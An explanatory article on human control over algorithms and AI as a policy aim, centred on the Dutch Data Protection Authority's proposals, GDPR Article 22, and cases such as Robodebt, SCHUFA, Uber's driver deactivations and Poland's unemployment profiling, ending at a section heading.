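# Human control over algorithms and AI as a policy objective

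## What the objective says and where it comes from

The core of human control over algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI), as a policy objective, is that people remain able to understand, and where necessary change, what computers contribute to decisions about them. Legislators and international organisations have adopted versions of this objective since the late 2010s. The Dutch version comes from the Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), which enforces privacy law in the Netherlands. Since January 2023 the authority has also monitored the risks of algorithms across all sectors, which it reviews about twice a year.

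The objective appears in the second of these reviews, the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* for the winter of 2023/2024. The authority wrote that the central aim of national policy "could be to ensure human control" as dependence on algorithms and AI grows, and that the country should therefore raise awareness of the risks and strengthen education. It called its proposals initial ideas and invited policymakers, social partners and civil society to develop them, so anyone who has to carry out the objective has only a few paragraphs and one diagram to work from. The Dutch original, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland*, came out in December 2023. The Dutch term for the aim, *menselijke regie*, is closer to "people in charge" than to checking or monitoring. It also appears in Gemeente.nu's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt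 voor AI- en algoritmerisico's*.

### A Delta plan for algorithms

The authority cautiously estimated that risks had grown during 2023, largely because generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) was reaching organisations faster than they learned to manage it. It pointed to an OECD monitor that tracks AI incidents through news articles and showed a roughly tenfold rise in a year, though some of that rise must reflect the press's new interest in AI. The authority also cited a survey by the consultancy KPMG in which, for the first time, more Dutch people thought algorithms were bad for society (26%) than good (22%).

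The Dutch Data Protection Authority argued that supervision alone would not be enough and proposed a master plan with targets for 2030. It took as its model the Delta plan, the programme of dams, locks and flood defences that the Dutch government began after floods struck the southwest of the country in 1953. The comparison conveys the scale and patience the authority had in mind. It fits the human side of the plan less well, because flood defences protect people regardless of what they know, and the authority wants people to protect themselves in part by knowing more about algorithms and AI.

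The plan has five parts: human control, secure applications and systems, organisations in control, a national ecosystem and infrastructure, and international standards and cooperation. The goal of human control is for people to know enough to use algorithms and AI safely and to be sufficiently protected against the risks. Two indicators should rise, knowledge within Dutch society and trust in algorithms and AI. The actions are education for young, working-age and elderly people, accessible complaints offices with clear follow-up, and algorithmic transparency. Neither indicator measures whether anyone corrected a wrong decision. In KPMG's figures, awareness of algorithms rose from about 45% in 2019 to more than 70% in 2023, while opinion of them became more negative.

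The human-control part of the plan does not mention the official who checks what the computer produces. The authority discusses that official a few pages earlier, among the measures that organisations find easier to announce than to carry out. Impact assessments and audits also fall under "organisations in control". Someone who followed only the human-control part would run courses and open complaints desks, and might never look at how a benefit office handles its files.

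### The terms, in one benefit application

Suppose a woman who picks fruit in summer and has little work in winter applies to her municipality for social assistance. The municipality uses an algorithm, a set of instructions that a computer follows to turn data into an output. A rule-based algorithm applies criteria that someone has written down, such as limits on income and savings, and anyone can read and dispute them. A learned algorithm gives her application a risk score, based on which combinations of features a computer found went with errors or fraud in thousands of old files. This is machine learning, a form of AI, and often nobody can explain in plain terms why her score is 71 and not 40. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, the organisation Algorithm Audit concluded that municipalities must be able to explain how they select people on social assistance for re-examination,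 and that complex learned methods cannot meet this condition.

If the computer rejects her and sends the letter with nobody meaningfully involved, she has received an automated decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme worked that way. It compared benefit recipients' annual tax figures with the income they had declared every two weeks, calculated a debt where the two did not match, and demanded repayment without an official's authorisation. The calculation did not allow for fluctuating income, so seasonal workers like the fruit picker received large, wrong demands. If her score goes instead to a caseworker who formally decides, the system is decision support. European privacy law attaches special safeguards to automated decisions, in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so a person's protection depends partly on which of the two a system really is.

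The provider is the company that develops the software and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the municipality that uses it. The caseworker is the reviewer, who checks the output and can change the decision, and the applicant is the affected person. For example, the applicant may have a high score even though the pay slips in her file explain the odd pattern in her income. A caseworker who follows the score anyway, or never opens the file, shows automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for contrary evidence, or in spite of it. Meaningful human intervention requires a reviewer with the knowledge, information, time and authority to reach a different decision. Human oversight is a broader term that also covers people who monitor the system over many cases and step in when it goes wrong.

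### Which humans

The term "human control" does not specify who should have control. In the fruit picker's case, it could be the picker herself, the caseworker, the municipality or the public, and they need quite different things.

A person affected by a decision needs to know that an algorithm played a part, roughly what it took into account, and where to turn if the result is wrong. They must also be able to supply missing information such as pay slips, reach a person, object, and get a new decision. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of a student at VU Amsterdam who suspected that online exam software failed to recognise her face because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found no demonstrable discrimination in her case, but she could raise the question only because she knew the software was being used.

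The authority expects more of the caseworker. At a minimum, it thinks reviewers must be able to form an independent expert judgement, have the expertise to control the machine, and be able to do the whole job without it. The last requirement is expensive because the municipality has to keep staff in practice at work that the software has taken over. Staff who check outputs under pressure and without enough expertise risk becoming what the authority calls a "human stamping machine".

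A municipality's control over an algorithm starts before the purchase. Its directors have to understand the risks well enough to decide whether to deploy the system at all. Afterwards, somebody has to know which algorithms are running and be able to alter them or switch them off. The organisation must also be able to show others that it has this control. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used algorithms against benefit fraud in a period when a large number of Bulgarian women lost their benefits, and its own fairness tests were too limited and unclear to establish whether the algorithms had discriminated. According to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026), the Dutch privacy watchdog found in November 2026 that the country's tax service fell short on ten of the twelve points it had checked. The service may well have conscientious reviewers,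 but it could not demonstrate meaningful human intervention.

Finally, the public exercises control through the municipal council and parliament. In a February 2025 paper, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) observed that algorithms and their developers increasingly determine what executive agencies used to decide at their own discretion. If a provider's engineer sets the score above which an application gets extra scrutiny, the engineer is making a political choice that voters cannot influence. Representatives can take back such choices without following the mathematics, but they need to know which algorithms are in use. In November 2023, the national algorithm register, a public list for government bodies, held only about 190 algorithms. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) lists further conditions, including time, money for regular independent checks, and access to outside expertise.

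In some fields the public's representatives and the watchdogs they appoint carry nearly the whole load. People whose data the intelligence services analyse seldom know it, so they cannot object. In CTIVD's *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026), the committee that oversees the two Dutch services reports that their use of AI and automated data analysis is developing faster than the accompanying rules, safeguards and AI literacy. (AI literacy is the knowledge and skill a person needs, in their own role, to use, supervise or contest such systems.)

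### From education to safe systems

The authority argues for the objective in only a few lines. It says the country should raise awareness and strengthen education so that users retain control and understanding of how outputs affect decisions. This, it says, supports trustworthy systems and encourages developers to build safe and reliable ones. The argument depends on three claims: that education gives understanding, that understanding gives control, and that control makes applications safer. Any of these could be false while the others hold.

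One could test whether education gives understanding by asking people, after a course or campaign, what an algorithm did in a decision like the fruit picker's and what she could do about it. General knowledge may not carry over to the particular case. A woman who has learned that algorithms can be biased still cannot tell whether one handled her application if the municipality does not tell her. People can also know that algorithms exist without knowing their rights. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* reports that nearly two in five respondents to a Dutch survey published in April 2026 did not know about their right to human intervention in consequential automated decisions.

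The step from understanding to control looks the weakest. A caseworker may see that a score is wrong but have only four minutes for the file, or need a manager's signature to depart from the score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority plainly knows this, since its remark about stamping machines mentions pressure as well as missing expertise, and two of its three actions (complaints offices and transparency) give people the means to act as well as lessons. Yet it treats control and understanding as if they arrived together. An applicant can also exercise control without knowing anything about machine learning, by objecting and getting a fresh decision from an official. A fair test would give trained and untrained reviewers the same wrong outputs, under normal working conditions, and count how many each group corrects.

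Whether control makes applications safer depends on what happens after a correction. If the caseworker overrules the score and reports the fault, and the provider or municipality repairs the system, the next seasonal worker benefits. Otherwise, the next seasonal worker gets the same score. The sixth edition of Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) finds that incidents often stay hidden and that organisations learn too little from them. Corrections can also go wrong if the people who make them judge worse than the computer did.

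### What became of the plan

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens repeated its call in October 2024. Its position paper *Bouwen aan de waardengedreven inzet van AI-systemen* (2024) sets out ten actions. The first is a national Delta plan with the same five parts. Another is to give everyone in the country, young and old, basic knowledge of how AI works and of its limits.

The plan receives little attention after that. The authority's summary of the fourth edition, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025), omits it and urges the country to stay on its present course. The summary instead offers a scorecard of nine "control pillars", which the authority has maintained since. The ratings range from "on course" through "needs attention" and "needs more attention" to "insufficient progress".

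| Control pillar | February 2025 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025/2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip on the development of the technology | Needs more attention | Needs more attention | Needs more attention |
| Understanding and control of new risks | Needs more attention | Needs more attention | Needs more attention |
| National AI ecosystem | Needs attention | Needs attention | On course |
| Trust in, attention to and knowledge of algorithms and AI in society | On course | On course | On course |
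| Rules and powers for supervision | On course | Needs attention | Insufficient progress |
| Usable, harmonised standards | Insufficient progress | Needs more attention | Insufficient progress |
| Registration and transparency | Needs more attention | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Sight of incidents, and lessons from them | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
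| Governance, risk management and auditing | Needs more attention | Needs more attention | Needs more attention |

Human control is not one of the nine pillars. The closest is the pillar on trust, attention and knowledge, which covers both of the master plan's indicators for human control. That pillar has been on course throughout, although Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens still describes public trust as fragile. People also need registration, transparency and sight of incidents to correct anything, and these have stalled or got worse. Someone relying only on the plan's indicators would miss these problems and conclude that human control is progressing well.

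The cabinet did not take up the plan in its only relevant formal response to these reviews. In April 2025 parliament's committee for digital affairs asked for a reaction to the fourth edition, and the state secretary for the interior, E. van Marum, replied on 21 August with Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). He agreed that managing the risks called for a more comprehensive approach and pointed to the government's new digitalisation strategy, in which AI is a main theme. Central government bodies had agreed to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, and he was looking into whether to make registration compulsory. He also described courses in AI skills for civil servants. He did not mention the master plan or human control, and the letter does not cover educating the general public, the first action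 on the authority's list.

This is weak evidence of a refusal. *Kabinetsreactie op periodiek AP rapport AI/algoritme risico's (RAN4)* (2025), the civil servants' covering note from the Ministerie van BZK, confirms that the committee had asked about the fourth edition, while the plan came from the second. Parts of the plan, especially the register, are going ahead under other names.

By February 2026 the requests from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had become more modest. It asked the new cabinet to invest in the register, the government's guidance on algorithms and supervisors, and to remain attentive. The master plan had named sufficient supervisory capacity as one of its actions, but the authority's own budget for 2027 is €56.8 million, €3.1 million less than in 2026, according to Monterie's *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (2026).

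### Similar aims elsewhere, and a doubt about the aim

Several international texts state a similar aim. The 2024 revision of the OECD's AI Principles (2019) calls for safeguards that include a capacity for human agency and oversight. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021) is the closest to the Dutch proposal, because it combines the principle that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility with one on public awareness and literacy. The European Union's AI Act goes further because it is binding. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Following an amendment, that duty will apply from December 2027 at the earliest ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

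All of these texts assume that human control is worth having, but people err and discriminate too. A caseworker with a low opinion of seasonal workers may turn down the fruit picker where a plain rule would have granted her the money. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied judges in New York who decide which defendants await trial in jail. They simulated releasing defendants based on an algorithm's risk predictions instead, and estimated that crime could have fallen by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail. If reviewers' corrections are on average worse than the outputs they replace, more control of that kind produces more wrong decisions.

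This is a good argument against automatically putting a person into every decision, but a much weaker one against human control in general. Robodebt applied one mistaken assumption to everybody at once, and no official was in a position to notice. A hundred caseworkers with different blind spots would have been unlikely to do as much damage. Somebody also has to find out whether people or computers make more mistakes at a given task, and change the arrangement when the answer changes. That is also human control, but the municipality and its council exercise it, and the caseworker does not have to. The benefit office might do best to let a simple rule grant the clear cases and send every intended refusal to a caseworker, but it can only know this by counting the errors that the rule and the caseworkers make.

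## Deciding which decisions need a person

Before the benefit office in the fruit picker's municipality can decide where to put its caseworkers, it needs a map of the process that shows where its computers affect applicants. Next, it has to find the points where the law requires a person. Elsewhere it can choose, and the best place for a person is often earlier in the process, even though a signature is easiest to add at the end.

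### Mapping the process

To draw the map, someone follows a single application from its arrival to its last consequence and marks each point where a computer's output changes what happens next. In the fruit picker's case, the web form may reject her application if it lacks a bank statement. A program then compares her declared income with tax data. The risk model gives her a score of 71, which puts her file in a queue for investigation, and she goes without money while she waits. Software drafts the decision letter, and a year later the old score helps select her for re-examination. The form turns some people away before they are scored, and the queue determines how long others go unpaid, but her caseworker would probably point only to the score if asked where the algorithm was.

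At each point the office should record whether the output selects, scores, ranks or decides, who receives it, and what happens if that person does nothing. If a file nobody touches is refused after 30 days, the computer is making the refusal, whoever's name is on the letter. The map should also cover people the software does not select. In its 2024 advice to the state secretary for taxation, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens observed that a system which marks 1% of applications as risky has also profiled the other 99%, as "low risk".

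Organisations easily miss such points. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the legal publisher Chambers, its main finding was that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. The sample is small, but the mistake is easy to understand. A recruiter who interviews all 20 people on a shortlist feels that she does the hiring, but if software rejected 400 others before she looked, it alone decided their applications.

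Even a complete list of a system's outputs may not show how the system changes the process around it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority calls this algorithm distortion, and its clearest example is parking control. A car with cameras and image recognition can check a city's streets for violations faster than an officer can. If notices go out no faster than before, drivers collect more fines before they have a chance to correct their mistake. Suppose a resident misreads a new sign and parks in the same spot every evening. An officer on foot might have come by once that week and left a ticket on her windscreen. The scan car passes daily and the first letter takes ten days, so she owes ten fines before she learns of her mistake. A flow chart would not show this change, because the city still detects a violation, checks it and sends a fine.

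Having a reviewer approve each of those fines would not help her, because each one is correct. The balance between helping people and punishing them has changed, and only the managers of the parking service can restore it, for instance by sending the first notice within a day. The authority also describes deliberate distortion. An on-demand bus saves fuel and time by skipping stops where nobody has registered for a ride, but passengers can no longer just turn up and wait, so the service becomes somewhat less like public transport and more like a taxi. The map should therefore give the speed and volume of each step before and after the organisation introduced the system, including the steps that stayed slow.

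### The test in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects for them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, following the EU's Court of Justice, reads this as a general ban on setting up such a process, which applies even if nobody invokes the right. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or legislation allows it. Under a contract or consent, the person keeps at least the right to have a human intervene, to give her own view and to contest the decision. Legislation that lifts the ban must contain suitable safeguards.

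The authority reads "decision" broadly, as any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual, even without a formal letter. A decision can count as "solely" automated even when a person is involved. It falls outside that term only if a person comes between the computer's choice and its consequences and can judge whether the choice is right in the particular case. For example, the authority treats a home visit by inspectors as an automated decision if, in practice, only the computer determines whether the visit happens and the official on the file does not know how the selection rule works.

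Most disputes will therefore be about whether an effect is significant enough. A tax assessment, a fine or a permit changes someone's legal position and always counts. For other effects, the authority's guidance is that a request for more information, some extra time and effort, or an ordinary, foreseeable check will normally fall below the threshold. So will a higher chance that an applicant's own mistakes come to light. Effects that last, recur or spread to other organisations will often exceed the threshold, and a higher chance of serious consequences can too. A decision is judged by what decisions of its type can do to people, even if it did not harm the person in question. Automatically granting social assistance is therefore an automated decision, as refusing it is, and also needs a legal basis.

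That basis is incomplete for Dutch public bodies. The Dutch act that implements the GDPR lets them automate decisions that do not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to analyse or predict something about a person. Selecting claims above a certain amount is profiling if the reason is that people who claim that much often make mistakes, but not if the reason is that a different statutory rate applies to those claims. The act leaves each public body to devise its own safeguards, which Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers invalid because the law has to bind the body it regulates. Each body must instead establish beforehand, in its data protection impact assessment, whether general administrative law protects people well enough in that process. The authority thinks it often can, if the body applies it properly.

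### When an earlier score is the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks (case C-634/21). The agency could argue that the bank made the decision, and the bank could argue that one of its employees did. As Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens summarises the judgment, a score has significant effects if the bank almost always follows it, because the score then determines in practice whether someone gets credit. In that case, calculating the score is itself the automated decision. If only the formal refusal had counted as the decision, an applicant could have faced a bank that could not explain the score and an agency that had not refused her credit.

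The benefit office can apply the same reasoning by counting how often caseworkers override the score. If they override only two high scores in a thousand, the scores probably determine the outcomes, and the process needs a legal basis as an automated decision. The judgment does not set a percentage, and a low override rate can also mean that the scores are good. But an office cannot tell whether it is using decision support or automated decision-making if it does not know its override rate.

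Public bodies also use scores to choose whom to check. The 2024 advice allows this without specific legislation under five conditions:

- The body has investigated the risk of discrimination in advance and dealt with it.
- It checks periodically whether the system discriminates anyway.
- Selection has consequences for a person only after meaningful human intervention.
- Selection does not automatically have other significant effects, as it might if the body shared the risk label with other agencies.
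- The person can find out about the selection, in principle at the latest when the final decision arrives.

The authority adds that a body may not use a selection rule if nobody can properly test its criteria, such as the weights in a neural network, because someone who suspected discrimination could not prove it in court. Algorithm Audit reached much the same conclusion about social assistance.

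The state secretary had asked about income tax, where selection rules sort every return into two lanes. If a return triggers no rule, the system issues the assessment automatically. The tax service calls this the green lane. The other returns can go to an employee. Many of the rules are profiling because they apply a general assumption to an individual, for example that first-time home owners often make mistakes. The authority nevertheless considers the green lane lawful, because the profile determines only that nobody checks the return, and the assessment itself follows the figures that the taxpayer, her employer or her bank supplied. An assessment after a manual check normally falls outside Article 22, since an employee has checked whether the assumption holds for this taxpayer. The authority worries more about side effects. If selection in one year led to selection in the next, with a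 full check each time, the same people would face constant scrutiny, which could itself become a significant effect.

The argument for the green lane holds only if people are not harmed when nobody checks their return. A taxpayer who forgets a deduction pays too much if her return is accepted as filed. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens partly meets this objection, because it wants systems to look for signs of mistakes that cost the citizen money as well as those that cost the state money. It also wants some cases to leave the automatic lane, such as when someone must pay a surprising or relatively large sum at short notice and this could force her into steps she cannot undo. Another example is when the public body may hold relevant information that the system cannot take into account. Where the law entitles people to give their view before an unfavourable decision, full automation is impossible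 because a computer cannot predict what they will say.

### Britain's looser rule, and the EU's proposal

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*). Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* introduced the new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and requires anyone assessing that involvement to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Article 22B keeps a ban, with exceptions, mainly for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. For all other significant decisions, Article 22C requires organisations to inform people and let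 them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows a minister, with parliament's approval, to specify by regulation what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

If the fruit picker lived in Britain and her file contained no sensitive data, a computer could refuse her without a specific law or contract permitting it, and she would get a human reviewer only if she asked for one. While the change was still a bill, the legal charity Public Law Project objected that it removed the existing right for all decisions except those using sensitive data. The reviewer's legal role has also changed. *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also a duty that organisations must fulfil. An organisation now avoids the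 rules in Articles 22B and 22C if it has a real reviewer before each decision, whereas one that provides a reviewer on request is complying with those rules.

The act sets a lower threshold for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If an official could have looked at a case but never did, the decision would seem not to count as entirely automated.

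In September 2026 parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the wider law on AI "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers. It called for an AI bill and a new regulator. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, it also wants prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and a duty to disclose when AI is in use. The finding about awareness matters most for Article 22C, because people who do not know that a computer refused them will not ask for a person. The article requires organisations to tell them, so this safeguard depends heavily on whether organisations comply and the regulator checks. The government's deadline to reply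 has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

The EU may loosen Article 22 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law proposed by the European Commission. The proposal would make clear that an organisation which meets the article's conditions may automate a decision even where a person could have taken it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, also expects the proposal to make automated decisions easier.

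Member states were at first reluctant to change the structure of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where the national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the change. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules, by the count in GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. EDRi assessed only a draft, so the outcome for Article 22 is open. The present article applies until the institutions adopt a new text, and an organisation that redesigns a process now should not count on the looser version.

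### Uber's deactivated drivers

Uber received the largest penalty so far for automated decisions under the GDPR. The case began when 171 drivers in France complained to the French privacy regulator, CNIL, through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch regulator handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, and it fined the company €824,990,000. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) dates the decision to 17 August 2026.

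Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes how Uber's software monitored drivers' driving and customer ratings. The software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated them for persistently low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Drivers with blocked accounts could not earn money through Uber, so the effect was plainly significant. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The EDPB, the board in which Europe's privacy regulators cooperate, states in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022 and that Uber has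 since stopped the violations.

Uber told Reuters that it strongly disagreed with the decision and thought the fine disproportionate. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, dates the events from 2020 and reports Uber's statement that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that automated systems alone no longer deactivate accounts permanently. Uber is defending its current practice, although the fine is for past conduct. Its statement is also more specific about permanent deactivations than temporary ones. Uber has more room to argue that the fine is disproportionate, although the amount is less than half the legal maximum, which Rijo puts at roughly €1.78 billion based on the company's 2025 turnover. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

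Even if the fine survives, the case is a limited precedent. The authority found that nobody had looked at the drivers' files, so it did not have to decide how much human review would have been enough. Its findings on temporary blocks are more useful to other organisations. Ratings fall over weeks, so a person can easily read the file before the company removes a driver permanently. Suspected fraud is more urgent, because a driver who takes needless detours may overcharge another passenger within the hour. Yet the authority counted temporary blocks for suspected fraud as unlawful automated decisions too. A company that wants to act within seconds would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, with its safeguards, or a much smaller automatic step, such as withholding one disputed fare while an employee on duty looks at the account.

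### Where to put the person

A person can approve each decision before it takes effect, reconsider a decision when someone asks, or supervise the system as a whole. Only approval in advance can prevent harm in an individual case, but it is also the most expensive option, and reviewers' attention may fade when nearly every decision they see is correct.

Reconsideration on request costs far less because reviewers see only disputed cases. Applicants may also bring evidence the computer never had, such as pay slips. But it reaches only people who know they can object and have the energy to do it. The decision also stands in the meantime, so a family that wins its case after four months may already have lost its home.

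Someone who supervises the whole system checks samples, watches totals and sets limits at which the system must stop. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests borrowing the circuit breakers of financial exchanges, which automatically halt trading when risks exceed a preset limit. A benefit office could stop sending automatic letters when refusals rise by a fifth within a week, until someone has found out why. This kind of supervision can cope with millions of decisions and detect faults that can't be seen in any single file, such as the resident's ten correct parking fines. It does not help an individual applicant with unusual circumstances, because one case barely affects the totals.

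Whether a decision needs a person should depend most on how much harm a mistake could do and whether it could be undone. If someone could lose her home, income or liberty, and a later correction could not restore what she lost, a person should review the case first. The next most important factor is how much judgement the decision requires. Dutch legislators justified automating child benefit and the adjustment of student grants to parental income by arguing that the law leaves little to weigh up in these cases, so a human adds nothing. By contrast, deciding whether an applicant "made sufficient efforts" to find work requires someone to consider her circumstances. A computer can estimate the answer from old files, but then it treats her like other people with similar files.

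Volume and speed determine how much human review is practical, and organisations tend to consider them first because they affect the budget. But they are poor reasons to give up human review of severe decisions. If a bank has two seconds to stop a suspicious payment, no employee can approve the block in time, but one can phone the customer ten minutes later. The computer takes the smallest step that limits the damage, preferably one that somebody can undo completely, and a person decides everything beyond that. If there are too many severe decisions for staff to review, the organisation can hire more people, narrow the group that the system selects, or give up automating that decision.

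### What 1,000 hours of review buys

Suppose a large benefit agency receives 10,000 applications a month. A computer approves the 7,000 that clearly qualify under fixed rules about income, savings and residence. Caseworkers review the other 3,000, which the computer would refuse or cannot decide. At 20 minutes each, these reviews take 1,000 hours, compared with 3,333 hours for reviewing every application. If each caseworker can spend 125 hours a month on reviews, the agency needs 8 caseworkers instead of 27.

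| Arrangement | Files a person sees each month | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Review every application | 10,000 | 3,333 |
| Review refusals and unclear cases | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| The same, plus a 2% sample of automatic grants | 3,140 | 1,047 |
| Refuse all 3,000 automatically and review only objections, if one in ten objects | 300 | 100 |

Under the cheapest arrangement, 2,700 people a month receive a refusal that nobody has reviewed, and Article 22 would require a legal basis that the agency may not have. Having a person review refusals and unclear cases is much easier to defend, but saving 2,333 hours this way also carries risks.

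Some of the grants will be wrong. A 1% error rate would affect 70 people a month. Some would receive money they have to repay. Others would receive too little, and nobody would notice, because a payment that is €80 short still counts as a grant. A 2% sample would contain one or two of these mistakes in an average month, and none in about one month in four. Over a year, the sample would give the agency a fair idea of its error rate, but it would find very few of the people affected.

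The definition of a clear case can also shift. A director short of money could relax the rules so that they cover 8,000 applications instead of 7,000. This would save another 333 hours, and the caseworkers would notice only that they had become less busy. So the agency should require somebody senior to approve and justify any change in the rules. The caseworkers' workload can also grow. If a recession raises the number of refusals and unclear cases to 4,500 and the agency hires nobody, caseworkers will have 13 minutes for each file.

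Caseworkers who see only doubtful files may start to doubt applicants in general, and they lose the practice they need to do the whole job without the computer. The sorting also affects applicants unevenly. The fruit picker's income varies with the seasons, so she would land in the slower lane every time she applied. The authority warned the tax service about this kind of repeated effect.

The agency can reduce most of these risks by using part of the time it saves. At 30 minutes per file, the 3,000 reviews would take 1,500 hours, still less than half the time needed to review every application. The agency could also mix some ordinary applications into each caseworker's pile. Some refusals are as clear as the grants. If 500 of the 3,000 applicants live outside the agency's area, a rule could redirect them to the right office the same day. That would free 167 hours for harder files, and the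 applicants would probably be better off than waiting for a reviewer.

### Agents that take many small steps

All of this assumes that somebody can identify when a decision is made, which is harder with AI agents. The Joint Committee on Human Rights describes these as small, specialised pieces of software that can make decisions, alone or together, to achieve objectives set in advance. If the benefit agency uses an agent for its correspondence, the agent might ask the fruit picker for a pay slip, set a deadline, fail to read the photo she sends, send a reminder to an address she rarely checks, and close the file. She would then get no money, even though none of these steps looks like a refusal.

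Having a person approve every step would be impractical. At 50 steps per application, the agency would have 500,000 steps to approve each month. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 4,170 hours, more than reading every application in full. It would also be a mistake to skip human review because each step is minor. The reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment suggests that a person should review the step that in practice settles the outcome, which here may be the finding that a photo is illegible.

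The agency can instead decide which actions need human approval based on their consequences. The agent may request, remind and sort by itself, within limits such as two requests per applicant. It needs a caseworker's approval to close a file, stop a payment or pass data to another agency, and the caseworker must see the steps that led to the request for approval. The process map also has to change, because an agent may take a different route with each applicant and a map of its usual steps soon goes out of date. A list of everything the agent has permission to do to an applicant stays accurate for longer, and the agency should review it whenever the agent gets access to another system.

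## Giving reviewers time, information and authority

A benefit agency that sends every intended refusal to a caseworker still has to make sure that the caseworker can recognise a wrong refusal and stop it. This is harder than writing the power to override into a job description. Staff in Poland's job centres had that power for five years and rarely used it.

### Poland's three profiles

In 2014 the Polish government introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Frontline staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the system scored every answer from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch. The interview left little room for personal circumstances. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas cites a question about the main obstacle to returning to work, which had 22 fixed answers. He reports that 2% of unemployed people were in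 profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that people in profile III could not join most back-to-work programmes and that nobody could appeal against a profile. A job seeker with the wrong profile therefore depended heavily on the adviser.

Advisers had formal authority to change the profile. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, explains in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) what held them back. Advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when or how to override. The way the system presented its results also made them hard to judge against an individual case. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

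*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) studied how the advisers used their authority. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) retells the findings as a warning. The advisers' handbook stated that the system recorded every change, even data corrections. A trainer who had helped design the tool told staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Advisers feared punishment for errors and rarely overrode the result.

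The profiles might mostly have been right, so rare changes don't prove that review failed. But fear of the ministry is a reason to leave a profile alone even if it doesn't fit the job seeker. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, criticises earlier research for concentrating on the mental limitations that make people over-rely on computers. It finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also shape what frontline staff do. A course on automation bias would have done little to help an adviser whose manager had banned changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the government decided to scrap the system by December 2019, after criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog.

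### Four conditions for effective review

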